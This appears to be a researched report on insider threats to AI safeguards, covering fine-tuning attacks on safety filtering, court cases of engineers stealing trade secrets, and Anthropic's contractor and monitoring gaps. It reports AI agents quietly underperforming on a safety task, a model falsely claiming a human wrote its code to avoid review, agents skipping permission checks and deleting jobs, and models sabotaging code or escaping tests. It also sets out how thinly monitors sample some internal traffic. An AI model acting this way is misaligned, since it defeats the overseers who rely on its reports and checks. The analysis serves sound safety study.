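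The team then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They had to repair the test first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the repaired test. Their other abilities showed no clear loss.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous material. This fits the "wrapper" account of refusals, since the filtered models had no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover.

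However, teaching a filtered model the missing subject may not cost much. Those 300 million tokens are about one part in 1,800 of the model's original training, and the attack took about 17 hours on two chips. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the computing cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. They expect the bottleneck to be good data. They note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make even though the material was fairly harmless, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

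That is a good reason to think filtering would hold up against a stranger, but a weaker reason to think it would hold up against an insider, because developers collect specialist data to test their models. The OpenAI team, for instance, could use in-house biology datasets, some of which took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. A company that filters its training data but gives its research staff access to such datasets loses much of the protection.

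Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information given to it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the passage. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. A person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search tool can match, on complex work, a model that has it.

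OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of biology in it. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full amount. This is weak evidence against filtering, because a model trained on half as much material about a subject still learns the subject. Casper and colleagues suggest that results depend on the details of the filter, and that removing whole scientific fields works better than removing narrow topics. *TamperBench* tested only defences based on refusal, so its results don't show how well filtering works.

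The most serious limit of filtering is that it may work only for some kinds of content. Other teams have filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but fails for propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which require no particular knowledge. A loss of control depends on propensities and on broad skills such as programming, planning and persuasion. A developer can't filter out those skills without ruining the product, and even hacking is hard to separate from defending a network. Filtering, the most successful form of hardening, therefore protects mainly against using a model to make weapons, and does little to stop a person who wants to set a model loose.

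### What a tougher safeguard would cost to break

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calculates how expensive a safeguard must be to break today to remain effective as attacks get cheaper. The post cites Epoch AI's estimates that better hardware cuts the cost of computing by a factor of 1.4 a year and better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor of 3, so the cost of a given attack falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. A safeguard that should still cost $10,000 to break in three years must therefore cost $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $740,000, to break today. The requirement has a ceiling, because nobody will pay more to break a safeguard than it would cost to train the same model without one.

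The post assumes that the cost of breaking a safeguard grows with the size of the model according to

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

where N is the number of weights and C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights. Nobody had published a measurement of k when the post appeared. If k is 1, so that cost rises in proportion to size, the $200 attack on a model with 7 billion weights becomes a $20,000 attack on one with 700 billion. Three years later, at the faster rate of decline, it would cost about $270. Larger models may fare worse than this, because they tend to learn from fewer examples. The faster rate is uncertain, though, as progress in algorithms comes in jumps.

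An insider who uses the company's chips doesn't pay for the computing. A $20,000 job would be 1/250,000 of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A better safeguard could still help by making the job bigger, since colleagues are more likely to ask about hundreds of chips running for weeks than about two chips running overnight. The safeguards in these experiments add very little time to the job, and whether anyone would use that time to intervene depends on who is monitoring the company's computers.

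### From refusals to goals

Nearly all of these tests measure whether a model will answer dangerous questions. A model that answers them all would presumably also accept an instruction to act on its own and resist interference, but the tests don't show how persistently or competently it would do so.

Other research bears more directly on a model's goals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The training material didn't mention ethics or the future of AI. Yet when asked open questions on unrelated subjects, the altered model gave some answers that were hostile to people, including statements that AI should enslave humanity. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance,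 the rate was about 6%. A later version, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported rates as high as 50% in some models.

The wider hostility didn't appear when the training examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause it. The effect also differs from removing refusals. A version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests accepted far more of them than the model trained on insecure code did, but it rarely showed general hostility. An insider who removes a model's refusals therefore doesn't automatically get a model with hostile aims, but one who trains a model for a narrow dishonest purpose might get one by accident.

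Such a change could be hard to spot. In one variant, the hostility appeared only when the user's message contained a trigger. About half of the answers were misaligned when the trigger was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent. The model would have passed a routine safety test that didn't include the trigger.

Follow-up studies have made the effect stronger and found an easier way to undo it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models that gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time but otherwise stayed coherent, and found the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, linked the effect to patterns inside the model that resemble a character learned from its training text. Training on a few hundred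 harmless examples restored normal behaviour, so a developer that notices the problem can probably fix it with little extra training.

A model's answers to questions are weak evidence about its goals. A model that praises AI rule in one reply out of five is behaving erratically, and these rates do not show that it would work towards AI rule over days or weeks. The results from Anthropic are more worrying because they involve actions. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. When they gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, although nobody had trained it to do that. The researchers had set up conditions in which the model was likely to learn to cheat, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often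 ordinary models behave this way.

### From laboratory models to an insider's model

Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones an insider would want, but some findings depend on size less than others. Removing refusals has worked at every size reported in these studies. In a few trials on larger models, Hossain and colleagues got a harmfulness score of 0.86 for a model with 32 billion weights, against 0.81 for its 8-billion relative under the same attack. For a 70-billion model the score was 0.93, against 0.83. The OpenAI team had no more trouble removing refusals from a model with about 120 billion weights. Developers still add refusals to leading models after the main training, so there is little reason to expect a different result for those models.

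Much less evidence supports the encouraging results. The tests of TAR and of filtering used models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, while the largest models have trillions. A larger model might infer filtered facts from related material that the filter let through, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak for their size and were not trained as chatbots or agents.

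The experiments also start at a point an insider may never reach. The researchers already had the weights, permission to change them and chips to work on, and they could fail dozens of times without consequences. An employee who did the same on a company's machines might leave dozens of failed jobs in the records, and would then have to put the altered model into service or get it out of the building. The OpenAI study, though realistic, was done openly by a team with its employer's support. Laboratory results show that refusals will barely slow down an insider who can change the weights and use some chips for a day, but they don't measure how many employees could get that far unnoticed.

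## Court cases against insiders at AI companies

Court records give some idea of how long an employee can misuse their access before anyone notices, and two cases offer the most detail. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recorder in a conference room. Alfozan has not stood trial, and the law presumes him innocent. Neither case involves model weights or an attempt to disable a safeguard, so they are useful mainly as evidence of how insiders get at secrets and how employers find out.

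### Ding and the plans for Google's supercomputers

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019. According to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026), the jury found that he had moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets. These documents described how Google designs its specialised chips and joins them into supercomputers that train large AI models.

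His motive seems to have been commercial. Prosecutors said that within weeks of the first copying, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese AI start-up. He then founded his own company in Shanghai and told investors that it could replicate Google's supercomputing technology, and that he was one of only ten people in the world who could do this.

According to the indictment, Google noticed in December 2023 that Ding had uploaded a batch of files, but he told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google then learned that he had presented his company to potential investors at a public event in China. It locked him out of its network and searched its existing records of his activity, which showed that he had copied far more in 2022 and 2023.

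Google noticed the loss about a year and a half after Ding first copied files. If he had taken a model, that delay might have been long enough for open-weight models to catch up with it.

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, because the law requires a company to take reasonable measures to protect such secrets. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. The jury rejected the argument, but giving so many people access still raises the risk of theft. If each of 160,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance of stealing the files in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 15%. If each had a one-in-100,000 chance, it would be about 80%.

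Ding's case is better evidence about the theft of know-how than about the theft of weights. Companies must share know-how widely so their engineers can work, but they can restrict access to weights more tightly.

### Why Ding's sentence was light

A grand jury first indicted Ding on four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. They pointed to his application to a Chinese state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

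Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as saying the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He upheld the seven convictions for trade-secret theft.

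On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year in prison less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The acquittals explain only part of this leniency, since each remaining count carried up to ten years. The defence had argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

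Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A year in prison might not be much of a deterrent to an engineer tempted by a well-funded start-up, although Ding also spent two and a half years under indictment. The length of the sentence would hardly matter to someone who wanted to set a dangerous model loose. A conviction also would not help the developer recover the weights.

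### The recorder at OpenAI

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations against Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, and the company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to use the room or join those meetings, but security footage showed him near the room on several dates before the discovery.

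The conference room itself had no camera until OpenAI added one, which recorded Alfozan entering and checking behind the television where the device had been, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had also used its own models to study the device and trace it to him. The company fired him and called in the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with one count of intercepting or trying to intercept spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

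Two days would be impressively fast, but the secret recording may not have started with the recorder. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. In a filing that Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) quotes from CNBC, they added that many of these involved possible trade secrets. If they are right, OpenAI missed several weeks of secret recording.

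Prosecutors have not said why Alfozan might have wanted the recordings. In their request to keep him in jail, they described frequent messages between him and a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) also reports that the FBI arrested him three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. Prosecutors said a Saudi military official then paid for his family's flight out of the country.

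Alfozan's lawyers said the couple had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and had bought the tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the recorder. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that they also said he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had a citizenship interview scheduled for November and intended to return. The timing of the tickets is a good point in his favour if the recording began in late September, but a weaker one if he was already recording colleagues at the beginning of the month.

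The court has also changed its view of the case. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). A letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay the whole bond, whatever its size, troubled Tse at that hearing.

On 24 November the judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan is to pay half, and three long-term friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Alfozan's lawyer said that prosecutors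 had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete.

In October, by contrast, the FBI's director and the Director of National Intelligence both presented the arrest as a matter of national security. Links to a foreign government are a reason to investigate someone, but they don't establish intent. The Ding prosecution had the same weakness, and the government lost half its convictions as a result.

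### Access to conversations

After the arrest, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. This is sensible advice, but the case shows that such controls would have to cover physical spaces as well as computer accounts. Officially, Alfozan already had no access to the room or its meetings, but he only needed to be able to walk around the building to make the alleged recording. No limit on his computer account would have prevented it, though a locked door or a camera installed earlier might have.

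Someone who wanted to misuse a model would gain much less from overhearing meetings than from having the model itself, but might still learn the algorithmic insights behind a coming model, or which colleagues control it and where security is weak. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company said it early in the investigation.

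### Allegations involving xAI and Iran

Two other cases involve engineers accused of taking confidential files. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files about Grok in July, around the time he sold about $7 million of xAI stock and prepared to join OpenAI. xAI says that it discovered the copying within about three weeks by reviewing its security logs, and that Li then admitted taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Claims in a civil suit against an engineer leaving for a rival deserve some caution, because the company also has a commercial interest in slowing the rival down.

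In February 2026 federal prosecutors in California announced an indictment of three engineers, two of whom had worked at Google. It alleges that they stole trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and sent some of the material to Iran. The secrets concerned the security of computer processors, including cryptography, so the case has less to do with AI models than the other three cases. Prosecutors say that Google's security systems detected one engineer's activity in August 2023 and the company cut off her access. Ding's main copying at Google had ended only a few months earlier, and nobody had yet noticed it.

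| Case | Access | Material at issue | Time before discovery | How it came out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Employee access to internal documents | Over 2,000 pages on chips and supercomputers | About a year and a half from the first copying | Google learned of his presentation to investors and searched its records | Guilty of seven thefts of trade secrets; a year in prison less a day; appeal under way |
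| Alfozan, OpenAI | Entry to the building, but no authority to use the room | Conversations, some possibly about trade secrets | About two days for the recorder; perhaps weeks for other recordings | Staff found the device | One charge; free on bond; presumed innocent |
| Li, xAI | Engineer's access to internal files | Confidential files about Grok | About three weeks, according to xAI | Review of security logs | Civil suit; temporary limits on his work |
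| Three engineers, Google and other companies | Employee access to internal files | Secrets about processor security | Not clear | Google's security systems, in one engineer's case | Indictment; presumed innocent |

The delays before discovery in the table are hard to compare. Ding's was in 2022 and 2023, and AI companies have had good reason to watch their staff more closely since then. The delay in Li's case comes from xAI's own account. These cases show only that discovery can take anywhere from days to well over a year.

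### No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) stated that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. No developer or government appears to have confirmed one in the year since, and none of the four cases concerns the weights of a frontier model.

There is no public example of an employee stealing a company's most capable unreleased model, but under a broader definition of theft, two leaks could reasonably count as theft by an insider. The weights of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024 reached the public without permission after the developers had shared them with selected outsiders.

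Someone could also steal weights without the theft ever being publicly confirmed. A developer may not know that its weights have been copied, or may know and prefer not to tell customers and investors. A government investigating a foreign intelligence service may have reasons to keep the theft secret. The absence of a publicly confirmed case makes frequent, careless theft of weights less likely, because stolen models would probably have turned up by now. It is much weaker evidence against a single competent theft by someone who kept the copy private.

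### Who ends up in court

The number of court cases is a poor guide to the number of thefts. A theft becomes a public case only if the company detects it, decides to report it or sue, and persuades prosecutors or a court to take it up. Nobody knows what share of insider thefts companies detect, or what share of those reach a court. If companies detect half of all insider thefts and one in ten of those reaches a court, four public cases would represent about 80 thefts. If companies detect 90% and half of those reach a court, four cases would represent only about nine.

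The same bias affects which motives appear in court cases. Ding wanted to build a company, and xAI's complaint suggests that Li took its files to a competitor to advance his career. A thief with such aims has to approach investors, buyers or a new employer, and each contact gives the old employer a chance to find out. Someone who wanted to run a stolen model privately, or to release it out of conviction, would not need these contacts.

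The law adds to the bias because the main federal offence of trade-secret theft requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner. That requirement fits a thief with a start-up much better than one who wants to free an AI system or cause a catastrophe. Prosecutors could charge the latter under other laws, such as computer-crime laws, but a search through trade-secret cases will mostly turn up people who wanted to make money.

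None of the four cases shows an intent to disable a model's safeguards, but four cases would be too few to rule out that this aim is common even if they were a random sample. If a share s of insider misuse had that aim, the chance that none of four random cases would show it is (1 − s)^4, which stays above 5% until s reaches about 53%. The earlier supposition that 95% of misuse comes from greed or ambition is plausible, but the court record is far too small to establish it.

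Much of what an insider could do to safeguards would not be theft, and the company could dismiss the person without telling anyone outside. If the public does learn of such an episode, it is more likely to be from a company's own report or a journalist, as with contractors' misuse of Claude models, than from a trial.

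## Incidents in which authorised people used models without safeguards

An insider may not need to steal an unrestricted model, because staff, outside testers and hired data workers already use versions with fewer safeguards. Most of the public evidence on problems with this access comes from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models up to 15 July.

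### One model with two sets of rules

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5, but classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and in Anthropic's apps such requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 runs with the relevant safeguards lifted, and at launch only vetted partners who defend critical software could use it.

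The difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is large in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at developing attacks on software, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is the model answering. Anthropic's tests suggested that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. Someone with a Mythos 5 account doesn't need to break them, so almost the only safeguard in that case is the decision about who gets an account.

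Anthropic also believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group to make biological or chemical weapons. It based this view on tests of the model's knowledge of such weapons by its own specialists, outside biologists and chemists, and a team from the consultancy Deloitte, who mostly used an early "helpful-only" version. A developer that gave no one access to such a version would know much less about the model it was releasing.

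Some customers have exemptions too. In 2025 Anthropic described giving certain users access to models without classifier restrictions, after staff checked each organisation's legitimacy, its record of following the rules and its information security. These checks are sensible, but they cover the organisation more than the individuals who later log in.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

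Anthropic pays outside firms to supply people who rate and test its models' answers. In May 2025 it released its first models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on these contractors' traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges without the classifiers. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

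None of the people involved had to bypass any safeguards, because a setting intended for Anthropic's internal use had switched off the blocking. The same setting had also switched off the record of which requests the classifiers would have flagged, although blocking and logging should have been separate layers.

Anthropic relied on the outside firms to vet the contractors. It concedes that many of them could not have screened out even the less skilled people it worries about, those with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. Even if each person's yearly chance of trying this were only one in 100,000, the chance that at least one of 50,000 people would try in a given year is 39%. That figure treats the contractors as a random group, but someone who wanted to make a weapon could have applied for the job for that reason. Anthropic writes that such a person could probably have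 got hired at one of the firms, for example to do red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

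This is reasonable evidence that ordinary contractors did not abuse the gap on any significant scale, but weaker evidence about the person Anthropic described, who would have been working as a red-teamer. If one of those 378 conversations had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. An employee's misuse would have been among the 757 conversations from Anthropic's own teams, which the reported reading did not cover.

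Anthropic also argues that the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, because the conversations were mostly short and serious help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so one of them could have spread a project over many short conversations. The length of the conversations is therefore less reassuring than the result of the search.

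When Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, the gap was still open and the company had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. It also said that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist.

### The contractors' key

In April 2026, an outsider alerted Anthropic to a different failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was not on general release.

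According to The Next Web, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The company said nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

Anthropic acted within 90 minutes of being told about the contractors, which is impressive. But they had already had the access for weeks, and Anthropic learned of it only because an outsider reported them.

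News reports from the same month probably describe the same incident. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident extended beyond the vendor's system. Lindner, a commentator, told Fortune (2026) that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. This is a guess, since careless control of a vendor's platform makes espionage easier but doesn't show that any took place.

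Closing the route could not take back any text the contractors had saved. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks biological misuse is unlikely in this case and worries more about distillation, training another model on the first one's answers. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts, according to ai.rud.is. Collecting that many in two weeks would mean about 30 an hour, which a program could easily do. No account suggests that the contractors did this.

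### What the monitoring of staff missed

Employees are harder to monitor than contractors because so much of their work runs through the models. Claude now writes most of the code that goes into Anthropic's products. Anthropic monitors this use mainly after the fact, by running two Claude models on samples of the traffic. The table shows the sampling rates given by ai.rud.is and thezvi and, for each rate, the chance that a monitor would sample at least one of a person's suspicious requests. If a monitor samples a share s of requests at random, the chance for k suspicious requests is 1 − (1 − s)^k, the same formula as for misuse by at least one of many employees.

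| Internal traffic | Share read | 10 requests | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Other answers with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
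| Other requests with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Everything else, inconsistently | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

A monitor will very probably read anything an employee does wrong in the usual software, but an employee who uses a less common route could make dozens of requests with little chance that a monitor reads them. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents in cybersecurity tests that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

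Misuse can also go undetected after a monitor has read the request. A further stage of software cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tested cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. People then review about 50 agent runs a week. The monitoring doesn't cover every employee, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to switch it off, which it left out of the public version. A staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This gives little reassurance about insiders, because the people who know the worst weaknesses work at Anthropic.

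The monitors also look mainly for misbehaviour by the AI. One check is for whether a model has violated its user's intentions. An agent that faithfully carries out a malicious employee's orders would pass that check, so the misuse would be detected only if it triggered another, such as the check for actions that weaken Anthropic's security.

In a case described in the Risk Report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks and ran without monitoring. No one noticed until one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

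The employee apparently meant no harm. A malicious employee could have run agents under the same conditions and told them to avoid anything as conspicuous as deleting jobs.

Anthropic says that controls it has added since would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These steps should prevent a repeat of the accident, but they will do less against someone who wants weaker protections and has permission to change the controls. In the longer term, Anthropic aims to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, whom it defines as "humans as well as AI systems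 themselves".

### AI agents as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, makes the case for counting AI systems as insiders. American government definitions of insider risk involve a person who has authorised access and uses it to cause harm, whether on purpose or not. AI agents increasingly have such access. The US military, for example, now runs models on classified networks. In laboratory tests, models have sabotaged work, blackmailed people, tried to copy themselves and lied about what they had done. But most government programmes against insiders apply only to "a person" or "personnel", so nobody has to vet or watch an AI agent as they would an employee.

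Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it may not occur in ordinary use. But their claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far. An employer can run a model through thousands of tests before giving it any access, which is not possible with a person. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, whereas employees differ in character. If one copy would misuse its access in some situation, the others probably would too.

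Some evidence from real work supports the comparison. Anthropic lists a case in which Claude, to avoid a second review, tried to claim that a human had written its code. Rules that require a second person's approval depend on knowing who is asking for it. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue* reports that an engineer at Meta was using an agent to analyse a question when the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without approval. A colleague followed the advice, which exposed sensitive data. OpenAI also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which its models escaped from their tests.

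The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes a case from the company's own safety research. A team of Claude agents was assigned to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. One agent decided that this amounted to getting around safety monitoring, so it stopped looking for new techniques and only refined existing ones. It recorded its decision in a notebook that the agents shared, and other agents followed its lead. The automatic scores looked normal, and no person read the notebook for three days.

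Anthropic was troubled that its agents had held back on safety work without anyone noticing. Thezvi replies that the task was a dubious one for an AI, and that the agents should have been free to refuse openly. Both have a point, but an agent that balks at weakening a safeguard can also obstruct a malicious insider, much as an objecting colleague would. A helpful-only model mostly removes that obstacle, though Anthropic noticed that even its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks.

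AI also changes how much one person can do. In a test Anthropic describes, two-person teams using Mythos 5 spent 16 hours designing a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With one exception, the misuse cases that Anthropic (2026) reported for December 2025 to August 2026 involved models less capable than Fable or Mythos. An insider may have access to a stronger model with fewer safeguards, and to the company's computers.

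The more accomplices an insider needs, the more likely it is that one of them will report the plan. Suppose a plan to sabotage a company's next model needs four helpers, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 59%. An insider who gives the same work to agents avoids that risk. The remaining risks to the insider are that an agent refuses or that monitoring detects the work, so unmonitored agents on sensitive machines are a serious security gap.

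### Evidence from a single company

These incidents show that access rules fail in practice, even at a company that takes them seriously and is willing to report embarrassing failures. They don't show how often the rules fail, because Anthropic chose which failures to describe and removed one incident from the public version. An instance of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review a draft against internal records, judged that incident among the most informative about how well the company's models behave. Anthropic published this criticism but still left the incident out. The trust that helps to govern the company can demand an outside review of these reports but has not done so. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

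Honest self-reporting can also be incomplete. After its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents. The search had left out some relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that the company had not fully answered whether there were only three.

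No rival of Anthropic has published anything comparable about its safeguards, according to The Next Web. Other developers also need contractors, testers and models with fewer safeguards, so they could have similar failures. They may have better controls, they may not have looked for failures, or they may have looked and kept the results private where no law requires them to report on internal use. Anthropic's record is a reason not to assume that their controls are better. In February 2026 it published a long and apparently sincere account of its risks while tens of thousands of contractors were using its models without the biological classifiers.

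## What happened when model weights became public

The contractors who misused Anthropic's models did so on machines the company controlled, so it could cut them off once it knew. A developer can't cut off people who misuse its model after the weights become public. Developers chose to release most public weights, but at least twice someone with authorised access posted them without permission. Both kinds of release provide evidence of what people do with a model once nobody can restrict access to it, though so far only for models that were weaker than the best closed ones.

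### LLaMA and Miqu

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone leaked the model on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The leaker had presumably received the files from Meta or from someone who had.

LLaMA was a raw text predictor with no refusal training, so Meta's vetting and licence were the only safeguards. US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta that the vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the model was now open to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

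Users quickly put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One person ran the 65-billion-weight version on a single data-centre chip, and another ran a 13-billion-weight version on a laptop. Meta filed takedown requests, but these couldn't remove the copies on private computers. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so the leak brought public access to this kind of model forward by less than five months.

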